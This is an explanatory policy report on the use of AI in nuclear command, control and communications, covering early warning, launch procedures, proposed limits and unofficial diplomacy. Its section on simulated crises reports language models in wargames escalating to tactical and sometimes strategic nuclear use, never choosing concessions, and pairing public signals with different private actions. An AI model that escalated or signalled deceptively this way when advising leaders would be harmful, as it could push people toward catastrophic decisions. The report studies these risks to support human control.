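# Keeping the most dangerous uses of AI out of nuclear operations: advocacy, law and diplomacy

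## Nuclear command and control and where AI enters it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that link a country's sensors, leaders and nuclear forces. Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. The other four are India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Each of the nine needs a way to detect an attack, decide what to do, and get orders to the crews who hold the weapons. Some of these states are now bringing artificial intelligence into NC3 or the systems that feed it, and campaigners and experts want to rule out the most dangerous uses.

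The danger of using AI in NC3 depends a good deal on where in the chain it is used. Such uses include software that predicts when an antenna will need repair, which hardly anyone objects to, and software used to warn a president of incoming missiles.

American planners describe the job of NC3 as "always/never". The weapons must always work when the President orders their use and must never work otherwise. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of the American system for the Federation of American Scientists, calls these demands positive and negative control. Faster warning and sturdier radio links help with "always", but "never" depends heavily on people having time to doubt what they see.

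Computers have been part of nuclear command and control since the 1950s, when the SAGE air-defence network used them to process radar data and track aircraft. By the 1970s, American warning satellites relied on computers to recognise missile plumes automatically by their infrared signature. Machine learning is a newer addition, in which software derives its rules from large amounts of data, often in a form its operators cannot inspect. Published accounts tend to fail to distinguish between tools that armed forces already use, tools they are developing or have said they will adopt, and ideas that exist only on paper.

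### From the first signal to the President

Hays puts the warning time for a land-based intercontinental missile attack on the United States at as little as 15 to 30 minutes, and for submarine-launched or regional missiles at only minutes. If the President wants to act before the warheads land, the attack must be detected, a response discussed and decided, and the order transmitted within that time.

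Satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System would probably see the launch first, from the heat of the rocket exhaust. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and northern England would then pick up the missiles as they came over the Arctic. Early warning consists of the satellites, radars and analysis that detect a possible attack and report it to leaders. American practice calls for indications from independent kinds of sensor, so that a fault in one instrument is not mistaken for an attack, although Hays allows that the satellite data alone might be enough to wake the President.

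This step uses an older kind of automatic plume recognition, and machine learning is still experimental. The US Missile Defense Agency has tested algorithms that pick missile trajectories out of cluttered data, and military engineers are exploring ways to tell real threats from space debris or reflected sunlight. A network in which AI would hand tracking from one American or allied radar to another during an attack is still an aspiration.

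The infrared satellites have a nuclear certification, granted through a formal process meant to ensure that they add no error or ambiguity to the chain. The Pentagon is now deploying many more satellites, of mixed quality, and Hays observes that this is happening faster than questions about how to certify them are being answered. An AI tool that combined both kinds of data would give the next officer in the chain a single answer of uncertain provenance.

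Officers must then interpret the signals. In the United States they do this in a series of scripted conferences over secure links, which begins with an assessment of the warning data and moves to a missile attack conference if the evidence grows stronger. In November 1979 a training tape caused a false Soviet attack to appear on the screens of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air-defence command. Officers convened a threat assessment conference but did not move to a missile attack conference.

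The better-known false alarm happened in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker near Moscow that received data from the country's warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile launch, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that the ground radars showed nothing. Investigators traced the signals to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his report was only one of the things the officers above him would have considered, so nobody can say that war would have followed if he had reported an attack.

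Petrov's case is useful mainly for what it shows about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. He could resist it because he had something to weigh against the computer's warning. A well-built AI tool for merging sensor data would have taken the silent radars into account and might have recognised the sunlight, but a badly built one would have hidden both in a single confidence score. Hays also makes the optimistic case that clearer warning data would leave time for longer conferences among more people. But he has to look outside nuclear operations for an example of the damage that automation and haste can do together. He uses the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis air-defence system and shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

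By this point the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and an emergency centre under the White House would be connecting the President with the Defense Secretary, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces. The uses of AI on record for this stage are only possible ones. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that the US Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center lists the President's voice conferencing system among the places where AI might be used. Hays considers software that would rank incoming reports in command centres. Overloaded staff would welcome it, but the ranking would also determine what the President hears about first.

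Launch authority, the power to order the use of nuclear weapons, belongs to the President alone, and advisers can only make recommendations. Hays says in one passage that the Defense Secretary shares this authority, but elsewhere in the same study he calls the President the sole authority, which matches the official documents Saalman surveyed. If the President dies or disappears, a general or admiral aboard an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified succession rules.

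An aide who stays close to the President carries the "football", a briefcase with war plans, codes and secure communications. The President can pick a prepared strike option or one that STRATCOM planners have adapted to the crisis. He must also decide whether to retaliate once sensors have confirmed a large attack, after the first detonations, or only after riding out the whole attack. Washington deliberately keeps its intentions vague. The deadline of 15 to 30 minutes applies only to a president who means to launch before impact, so the argument that machines must speed up the decision gets weaker the longer a country is prepared to wait.

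Decision support is software that sorts information, predicts or recommends options but does not itself decide. A nuclear example would be a tool that simulates how Moscow might respond to each strike option while the President is still talking to his advisers. Hays proposes something like a war game running in near real time. STRATCOM's official plans are vague. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and asked for data scientists to help. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told the command's Deterrence Symposium in 2026 that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while it modernised NC3, as Salem reported in *STRATCOM*. Correll mentioned the two efforts together but did not say that AI would go into NC3. Hays's reading in January 2026 was that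 the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

### The order and the launch

The President authenticates the order by identifying himself with codes from a card that officials call the "biscuit". The Pentagon command centre turns his decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order, and sends it by several routes at once, including radio and satellite. Submarines can receive it while submerged, through very-low-frequency signals from aircraft that trail long wire antennas.

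The plans for AI are a little more concrete here. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is developing autonomous software agents to defend military networks against cyberattack. The satellites due to replace the current protected communications fleet by the 2030s will be designed to leave room for machine learning. Using AI to reroute nuclear orders around jamming or damage faster than an operator could is so far only a proposal.

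Such a rerouting tool would be a nuclear example of a "human on the loop" arrangement, in which the system acts by itself and a person can step in to stop it. (Saalman cites a documented American use of the phrase, but it comes from tests of autonomous F-16 fighters, not nuclear operations.) Hays warns that automatic changes to communication paths could cut out key decision-makers and thereby shift authority to whoever remained connected, without anyone having decided that it should shift.

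The present communications satellites, called Advanced Extremely High Frequency, have nuclear certification and would carry launch orders, but in practice they mostly serve conventional forces. The sharing of sensors, networks or weapons between nuclear and conventional forces is called entanglement. An enemy who jammed one of these satellites to win a conventional battle would also be interfering with American nuclear command, and Washington would have to guess which he intended. Entanglement also gives AI an indirect route into nuclear command. The Pentagon is building a network called CJADC2 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons in conventional war, with AI to combine the data. Hays thinks its core tools bear directly on the modernisation of NC3. A rule that covered only equipment labelled nuclear would therefore miss a good part of the information that reaches the President's conference.

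At the far end of the chain, missile crews check that the message is genuine. Two authorised people must confirm and act independently, and no one person knows enough to complete the critical steps alone. This is a human-in-the-loop arrangement, meaning that the system cannot act until a person has authorised the action. That person may still lack the time or information to refuse, and Hays notes that nominal oversight often collapses under time pressure, complexity and automation bias.

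Most American weapons also carry permissive action links, electronic locks that open only to an authorised code. Their designers meant them to slow things down, which fits badly with software tuned for speed. Hays proposes using AI to improve authentication and spot anomalies at this stage, but also lists ways an attacker might corrupt or deceive it. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but nobody can disable an intercontinental missile once it has left the silo, so a mistaken missile launch cannot be undone.

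Little AI is reported in the weapons themselves. Saalman found no explicit mention of it on the Trident submarine missile, and the guidance system of the land-based Minuteman III does not learn or adapt. AI is used around the weapons, in drones that inspect the skin of B-52 bombers and in modelling software that helps the National Nuclear Security Administration look after the warhead stockpile. Saalman also notes that OpenAI announced a plan in January 2025 to supply its models to as many as 15,000 researchers in the national laboratories, partly for work on nuclear weapons security. These all count as nuclear operations in the broad sense, but none involves warning a president of an attack.

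### Perimeter

The sequence so far works only if somebody survives to give the order. In case nobody does, British prime ministers write "letters of last resort" instructing the captains of the Trident submarines what to do if all contact is lost. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers nicknamed the Dead Hand and often describe as a machine that would have launched the arsenal on its own.

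After the Cold War, people who had worked on Soviet nuclear command said that designers had considered a fully automatic launch system, but that the one that went on duty in the mid-1980s kept people in it. By their account, the high command first had to activate the system in a crisis. Sensors then monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, while the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch command rockets, which would broadcast the launch order to surviving missiles as they flew.

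Perimeter automated much of the assessment and transmission but left a human decision between them, so the common claim that it was fully automatic is wrong, or at least much too simple. It is harder to say how much of a safeguard that decision was, since the evidence is largely the testimony of insiders. The decision would have fallen to a few officers underground, cut off from everyone, with little evidence to weigh against instrument readings that their country was being destroyed. Petrov had radars that showed no attack, but these officers would have found every communication line silent, which the system counted as evidence for firing.

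### What is public, and where

Nearly everything above about present-day systems is American, because the United States publishes far more than any other country. Even there, the certification rules for NC3 are classified. Saalman's February 2026 survey systematically attempts to compare the American record with those of China and India, but much of its material on AI in nuclear systems describes potential uses, often qualified by words like "may" and "thought to".

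China has said it is improving its strategic early warning and rapid response, but most of what outsiders know about its NC3 comes from secondary sources. According to an American-sponsored study that Saalman cites, launch orders would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, to the missile units. Evidence of AI work is fragmentary. A state missile manufacturer began work in 2015 on deep learning that combines data from several radars to recognise targets. The air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on predicting the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre on the way to their targets. Both projects would be useful for nuclear warning, but they don't show that AI is operating in China's nuclear warning system today.

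India published a short description of its nuclear command in 2003. Only a Political Council under the Prime Minister can authorise nuclear use, and an Executive Council under the National Security Advisor advises it and carries out its orders. The government publishes almost nothing about AI in that structure. A defence ministry report of July 2022 on military AI covers uses from logistics to autonomous weapons but does not contain the word "nuclear". Indian diplomats have refused to talk to Saalman about the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. The director of a state missile laboratory was more specific in February 2025, saying that the laboratory was using AI to streamline production, including that of the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi missiles, but this is a use in manufacturing rather than in command and control.

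The survey does not cover Russia, France, Britain, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Outsiders learned how Perimeter worked only after the Soviet Union, which built it, had collapsed, and that is a reason not to guess in either direction about the countries the survey leaves out.

No public evidence shows that any government has given an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The dispute is mostly about the steps before a launch order, where software could shape what leaders believe is happening and how long they think they have to decide.

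## Which uses of AI campaigners and experts want ruled out

Almost everyone who writes on the subject agrees on the narrowest proposed limit, that AI should not be able to order a nuclear launch. Fewer agree on limits that apply earlier in the process, to the warning data and advice that leaders receive. Broader proposals would physically separate AI-assisted warning from launch systems, keep AI from selecting nuclear targets or retaliatory options, or keep large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) out of nuclear decision support. The broadest would remove AI from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) altogether.

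### Five possible limits

Denying AI launch authority means that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons and must also carry out the decision. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, find that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised some form of human control. Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the danger of automated launch is "relatively easy to proscribe".

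This limit would forbid something like the fully automatic system that Soviet designers considered before they built Perimeter. It would change little today, since no government is known to have handed launch authority to a machine, and it would not restrict the use of AI to shape what a leader sees and hears before deciding. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) report from closed meetings that some officials from countries without nuclear weapons also dislike the principle because they worry that a promise of human control makes a human decision to use nuclear weapons sound legitimate.

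Physical separation would go a step further. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association in Washington, wants nuclear-armed states to build firebreaks into their command systems, meaning technical or procedural barriers that stop an AI output from leading to nuclear use without human approval. His July 2026 speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), gives the example of keeping AI tools for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. This is hard to apply literally, because launch authority in the United States belongs to the President, and the warning has to reach him somehow.

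The Future of Life Institute wrote its *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, after three years of meetings among experts from the five nuclear-weapon states. The framework puts the air gap in a more workable place, between the launch command and the systems for early warning and decision support, with no cable or radio link joining the two sides. Officers would read an AI-assisted warning on one system, discuss it with the President, and prepare any launch order on a separate system. An intruder who took over the warning software could deceive people but could not write or alter an order.

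Engineers can use a one-way data link where a connection has to stay open. A typical design has a light source at one end of a fibre and a detector at the other, with no return path, so traffic can physically move in only one direction. Neither Kimball nor the institute asks for such links, but they illustrate what a firebreak can and cannot do. A one-way link from a satellite data centre to a command post would let warnings out while preventing an intruder at the command post from tampering with the sensor data. It would also transmit false warnings. An air gap has the same weakness, since an officer who believes a false warning will pass it on himself. A one-way link from the warning system to the launch system would give no protection, because it would still let signals through in the dangerous direction.

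Kimball also wants a ban on using AI-assisted software to select targets in nuclear war plans, or to revise targets and strike options as a nuclear war develops, which is called "adaptive targeting". He fears that a president with minutes to act would receive a list of countermoves devised by an algorithm. In a later editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) adds that such lists may leave out more creative responses. That is a reasonable worry, because someone under extreme pressure is unlikely to think of an option that isn't on the list, such as waiting or telephoning the other side.

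A ban on AI target selection would still allow AI-assisted warning and the intelligence software that finds the targets. Shanahan considers this kind of tracking especially destabilising, because a country that thinks its mobile launchers and submarines are no longer hidden has a reason to fire them early.

Hays disagrees with Kimball about response options and targeting, and supports uses of AI that Kimball would forbid. He recommends that AI help prepare initial response options and, after an attack, help work out which forces have survived and which communication routes still function. He says these tools should assist human decisions without bypassing them, and he rates AI-assisted targeting as a medium risk because software could misread an opponent's intent.

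Campaigners and experts more often imply than propose a ban on large language models in nuclear decision support. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that such models were "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions, and Kimball repeated the judgement in July 2026. Shanahan asks that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, a milder measure than a ban. Military designers have a particular reason to want these models, because there have been very few nuclear crises from which software could learn. Su and colleagues observe that this lack of data pushes developers towards models trained on general text.

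A language-model ban would keep chatbot-style tools from summarising intelligence or drafting options inside the nuclear command system. It would not affect other machine learning, such as the algorithms that pick missile tracks out of radar clutter. Nor would it stop language-model output from reaching nuclear decision-makers indirectly. An analyst who has nothing to do with nuclear weapons might use a language model to draft an assessment, which a colleague then quotes in a briefing that reaches the President's advisers. Shanahan thinks this indirect route is a more immediate danger than most people realise.

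None of these writers asks for a ban on all AI in NC3, which would be the most far-reaching option. Kimball proposes separating AI-assisted warning from launch, which presupposes that such warning will exist. Su and colleagues assume that blanket prohibitions are unlikely because governments want the military advantage. Shanahan invokes the precautionary principle and allows that thorough evaluation might justify outright prohibitions in some places, but he does not want to halt adoption.

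A total ban would also need a definition of AI. American satellites have recognised missile plumes automatically since the 1970s, so a ban on automated recognition would disable a warning system that already works. A ban on machine learning alone would be easier to define, but it would still rule out harmless uses such as maintenance forecasts. Even then, AI in conventional sensors and intelligence agencies outside NC3 could still produce information that informs a nuclear decision.

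### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. Governments have not agreed on a definition of it, and Su and colleagues point out that governments have not specified which actions leading to a nuclear decision must be left to humans. A clearer definition would help but would not remove a difficulty caused by the rarity of real attacks.

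In an example with invented numbers, a warning system examines 1,000 ambiguous events a year, such as rocket tests, falling debris and sunlight on clouds. It detects 99.9% of real attacks and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of harmless events. Each event has a one in a million chance of being an attack.

- Real attacks expected per year: 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001, or one in a thousand years.
- Correct alarms per year: 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999.
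- False alarms per year: 999.999 × 0.001, or about 1.
- Share of alarms that are real: 0.000999 ÷ (0.000999 + 1), or about 0.1%.

The manufacturer could truthfully call this system 99.9% accurate even though 999 of every 1,000 alarms would be false. After an alarm, an officer who had heard only the accuracy figure might easily mistake it for the probability that missiles were on their way.

A second sensor helps a lot. If it has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm about the same event only once in a thousand years. Real attacks are equally rare in the example, so when both sensors report an attack, there is about an even chance that it is real. This calculation no longer holds if the errors are connected. An AI tool that merges the two data streams into one score may add an error of its own, and the officer can no longer tell whether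 both sensors detected an attack or the tool produced a false alarm.

The one-in-a-million figure matters just as much. If a severe crisis raised the chance of attack to one in a thousand events, half of the single sensor's alarms would be real. Software can't learn the right figure from past cases, because no warning system has ever detected a real nuclear attack. Somebody has to judge it from politics and strategy, as Petrov did in 1983.

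Automation bias and a deadline could make a human in the loop much worse at catching false alarms, even if no rules changed. Again with invented numbers, officers who have time to consult other evidence might reject 99 out of 100 false alarms. With one false alarm a year, a mistaken warning would get past them about once a century. If haste and trust in the machine lowered their success rate to nine in ten, it would happen about once a decade, and at one in two, about every other year.

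A deadline can force officials to decide before the evidence needed to check a warning arrives. Suppose a warning leaves the President ten minutes to decide and send an order. Officials spend the first three minutes connecting the participants and reading out the assessment, and they need the last two to authenticate and send the order. That leaves five minutes to question the warning. If the radars cannot confirm or contradict the satellites until nine minutes after the warning, their report comes a minute too late for the discussion, and the participants must decide with little to go on except the software's confidence score. Hays warns of this effect when he writes that automated acceleration may bypass the sensors needed for corroboration.

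Social pressure also pushes officers to go along with the system. An officer who wrongly overrides it has dismissed a nuclear attack, while one who goes along with it can say that he followed the best information available. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Higgins (2025) warns that people who often work with AI may stop monitoring it closely and hesitate to overrule it. Shanahan adds that leaders may not even know that AI has shaped the information in front of them, and so have no particular reason to check it.

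Several proposals are meant to make the human check more effective. The Future of Life Institute wants another source of input whenever probabilistic AI is used for threat detection. Higgins suggests running several algorithms trained on different data, although algorithms that depend on the same faulty satellite would still fail together. Hays would redesign the screens to show leaders the trade-offs of different scenarios, including diplomatic ones, instead of only a yes-or-no choice. All of these take time to use, so none works if the deadline is short enough.

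### What language models do in simulated crises

The public experiments on AI and nuclear decisions mostly test large language models, which researchers can study without access to anything secret. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had models play invented countries in wargames. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated, and in rare cases the games ended in nuclear use. The escalation came in sudden jumps that followed no reliable pattern. Those models are now old, and newer studies are more informative.

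In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study from King's College London, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne described them only in words so that the models had to infer which were more severe. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and the opponent was not told.

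Payne reports that 95% of the games involved mutual nuclear signalling, meaning alerts, posturing and demonstrations in which neither side uses a nuclear weapon against the other. He counts actual nuclear use separately. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Strategic nuclear war |
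|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played a leader 14 times, counting both sides of its match against itself, so a single game changes a percentage by about seven points. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule raised an already extreme move to the maximum. Gemini did so once, deliberately, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

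Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne cautions that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they were part of. The deadlines were also limits on the number of turns, after which the losing side had lost for good, so the experiment is little evidence of how a president would act with ten minutes to judge a warning.

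The options included eight forms of concession, from a minimal gesture to complete surrender, but no model chose any in any game. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position.

Payne's forecasting results are directly relevant to the decision-support tool Hays has in mind, which would predict how an adversary might react to each American move. The models forecast fairly well in open-ended games. Claude's predictions missed by an average of 85 points on a scale that reached 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. But the models' forecasts could fail badly near a deadline. In one game, Gemini identified the possibility that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might be hiding preparations for a strategic strike, but still forecast only a threat, just before the game ended in strategic nuclear war. A tool with a good average record could fail in the same way when a leader most needed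 it.

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI released the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark in August 2026. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control, proliferation and non-proliferation. The researchers varied the country that the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, sometimes added sentences about a threat to national survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike. This produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, with the possible answers in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

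In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of nuclear answers ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all the nuclear answers recommended threats. No model recommended using nuclear force in 2% or more of its responses, and Claude never recommended it.

The models often changed their answers when a question was repeated. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% of them a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Across the eight models, about 31% of recommendations were nuclear when the adviser was working for North Korea, compared with 10% when it was working for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this difference bias because real nuclear doctrines differ.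 Adding the sentences about national survival and a strategic strike significantly raised the share of nuclear recommendations for three models, by up to 8.3 percentage points.

Consistency would not be enough to show that a model is safe either. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and recommended no escalation more often than any other, but it also had the highest rate of actual nuclear use, at 1.9%.

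GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but hardly ever recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Payne counts a game if a model, playing to beat an opponent, uses tactical nuclear weapons even once in as many as 40 turns. The benchmark counts individual answers to separate questions, with nothing to win. A government that tested a model only with isolated questions might therefore learn little about how it would behave in a long confrontation.

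These studies show that the choice of model, the wording of a question and chance all affect the advice. That is good evidence against trusting an untested language model with nuclear options, and it gives officials who buy such tools specific problems to test for. The results cannot be used to estimate the chance of nuclear war. The studies use general-purpose models, and a military system with its own instructions, documents and software tools might behave better or worse. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether the models are more reckless than the officials they would advise. An earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China wargame and found that the models could be more aggressive, but that game had no nuclear options.

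Above all, these simulations include no human president who could accept, question or ignore the advice. They also provide almost no evidence about software that classifies radar tracks or infrared signals, which is a different technology from language models. The simulations support strict limits on language models in decision support, but they give no reason to ban AI from early warning.

### The case for using AI

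The poor record of warning systems makes improvement attractive. Software that compared many kinds of data might have spotted the errors behind the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 within seconds. In the invented example above, an AI tool that cut the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% without missing more attacks would reduce false alarms from one a year to one a decade. Anyone who wants to keep AI out of early warning has to explain why it is worth accepting nine more false alarms a decade.

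AI could also give leaders more time. The Future of Life Institute, which wants strict limits, acknowledges that software that finishes an analysis faster than a person would gives officials more time to assess the result. Higgins makes the same argument for the United States. He wants governments to use the minutes saved for deliberation and insists that warning systems must still work when the AI fails.

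Protecting communications may be the most persuasive use of AI. A leader who expects to lose contact with his forces has a reason to launch early. Software that detects an intrusion or finds a way around a jammed satellite could let him wait, making nuclear use less likely. Hays argues for putting resilience ahead of speed for much the same reason. Human judgment is also fallible, and Kimball himself warns that the few people with the power to launch may act irrationally.

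Each of these points has a good reply. Better warning can tempt a government to rely on it. Su and colleagues note that a policy of launching missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive is workable only with very effective early warning, so reducing false alarms might also make such a policy look safer than it is. The Future of Life Institute observes that speed is an advantage while only one side has it. If both sides speed up, neither gains time, and both may hand more of the work to machines.

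The claim that AI would reduce false alarms also needs evidence that would be hard to get. Developers can test an algorithm against old rocket launches and simulated attacks, but they have no recordings of a real nuclear attack, and an enemy would try to deceive the system in ways the tests did not include. AI may well reduce the familiar kinds of false alarm while adding strange new ones. Nobody can tell from public evidence whether that would be an improvement overall, and the answer probably differs from one sensor to another.

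### Where a line could fall

The experts most often cited as moderates agree with the campaigners more than it seems from the debate. Shanahan welcomes AI in warhead safety and scientific work, sees possible benefits in early warning, and rejects any AI role in authorising or executing a launch. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, see both opportunities and risks in using AI in the nuclear chain of command, and call governments' promises of human control a valuable first step. They report that the Pentagon has given nuclear uses lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though it is adding some AI to the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications.

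That description seems slightly at odds with Admiral Correll's testimony to Congress in March 2026. The STRATCOM commander said AI was "now integral" to his command's mission and helped it interpret large streams of data. Both accounts may be right, since STRATCOM does a great deal of analysis outside NC3, but there is too little public information to tell.

Hays sorts uses in the most detail. He puts equipment diagnostics, maintenance forecasts and training simulators in a low-risk group. His medium-risk group contains software that reroutes communications, assists targeting or ranks the information reaching a command centre. His high-risk group includes strikes without human authorisation, launch decisions driven by opaque threat assessments, and crisis advice that officials treat as authoritative because they are short of time.

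Hays elsewhere recommends AI advice in a crisis, which is consistent with the last of these only if officials under pressure treat the advice as one opinion among several. His own account of automation bias gives little reason to expect that, so Kimball has the better argument on this point.

If each side is partly right, a sensible line would depend on whether people can check an AI output against independent evidence before they have to act on it. AI could stay in maintenance and war-gaming, because an engineer can inspect an antenna that a program predicts will fail, and planners can spend months examining an AI-assisted war game. It could also be allowed in early warning if it has no data connection to the launch system, officers can see the raw readings, and data from at least one sensor reaches them without passing through the same software.

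If AI software produced a list of retaliatory options in the middle of an attack, the people in the room would have no way to check within a few minutes whether the list was sound. They also could not check a language model's prediction of how Moscow would respond. Both uses should therefore be ruled out, even if the software performs well in exercises.

A government could accept this test and still reject Kimball's proposal to keep AI out of the selection of war-plan targets even in peacetime, when there is plenty of time to check its work. Cyber defence is a harder case, because software that blocks an intruder or reroutes an order may have to act before anybody can review it, and waiting for approval could mean losing the link. A possible compromise would let the software defend and repair the network by itself but forbid it to remove anyone from the chain of command or alter the content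 of an order. Before anyone relied on that restriction, engineers would have to show that they can enforce it on a damaged network during an attack.

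## How civil society tries to get limits adopted

Campaigners, think tanks and scientists can put limits on AI in nuclear operations on the agenda, draft text for governments to adopt, and bring officials and experts together in unofficial talks. They can also lend a proposal moral or scientific authority and monitor what governments do about it, but they cannot order a government to keep AI out of a warning centre. The field is small, so the same organisations and funders appear repeatedly.

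### Unofficial talks and draft text

Unofficial talks let people from rival countries talk without committing their governments. Diplomats call them "track 2" if only private experts attend and "track 1.5" if officials come too. One series, the Normandy P5 Initiative, ran from January 2022 to December 2024 and involved politicians, military officials, scholars and AI specialists from the five nuclear-weapon states. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group organised four in-person meetings, several online conferences, and consultations with the five countries' disarmament ambassadors. The Future of Life Institute and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation supported the series, with occasional help from the Swiss foreign ministry and the French region of Normandy.

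Participants in the Normandy meetings started with catastrophic risks in general and gradually narrowed their focus to AI in NC3. Meanwhile, worsening relations among the five governments interrupted their official contacts. They do jointly sponsor a dialogue among experts and young scholars, begun in 2009, but it does not cover the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

In February 2025, the Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group published a framework that is a clear case of outsiders writing text governments could use. One part already has the form of an agreement, in which the parties would undertake not to use AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) to disrupt or break into each other's nuclear systems, and not to poison each other's data. Another part proposes a short declaration of human responsibility for nuclear decisions. The leaders of the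 five nuclear-weapon states could issue it as a follow-up to their January 2022 joint statement on avoiding nuclear war, and the UN Security Council could endorse it.

The five have made statements like the declaration before, separately or in small groups, so it would be the easier of the two to adopt but would add little. The undertakings on data and cyberattack would add a lot, but nobody has a good way to check them. The drafters concede that inspectors can count missiles but cannot see algorithms, and they put off transparency to "a distant future". They also warn that a government might deny the risks to calm the public while investing heavily in the technology.

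Workshops in Washington reach people closer to American budgets and requirements. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists held an unclassified one-day meeting on AI and NC3 for 30 people, including some from Congress and the executive branch. According to its paper *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the attendees knew of no American guidance or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to the system. They also thought that much of the existing equipment was too old to run modern AI, which left time to settle the rules before it was replaced. The federation's most practical recommendation was to compare any AI tool with other ways of getting the same benefit. For example, a change of doctrine might give the President more time with less risk than new software.

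A second meeting, in February 2026, drew more than 60 people and heard from Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Representative Don Bacon, a Republican. Participants complained that policymakers often know too little about AI models to write precise rules, while AI developers know too little about nuclear operations to foresee how their products would behave there. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the federation's account of the meeting, presents options rather than recommendations, and participants did not necessarily endorse them. One option was for Congress to reinforce limits through defence legislation. Another was to require new tests and authorisation before tools bought for support work could be used in nuclear decisions. The participants did not agree on whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous.

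The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that tries to connect technology companies with the national security world, writes more directly for the military. Participants at its April 2025 workshop concluded that no existing framework credibly covers certifying AI in military systems, let alone in NC3. They also wanted war games that test decision-support tools under stress. In December the institute announced in *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) that it had money from Longview Philanthropy for an executive committee and four working groups, which will study competition between states, perspectives from around the world, technical trends, and norms. The institute expects its readers to include STRATCOM, the National Security Council, the governments of nuclear-armed states and the companies that build AI.

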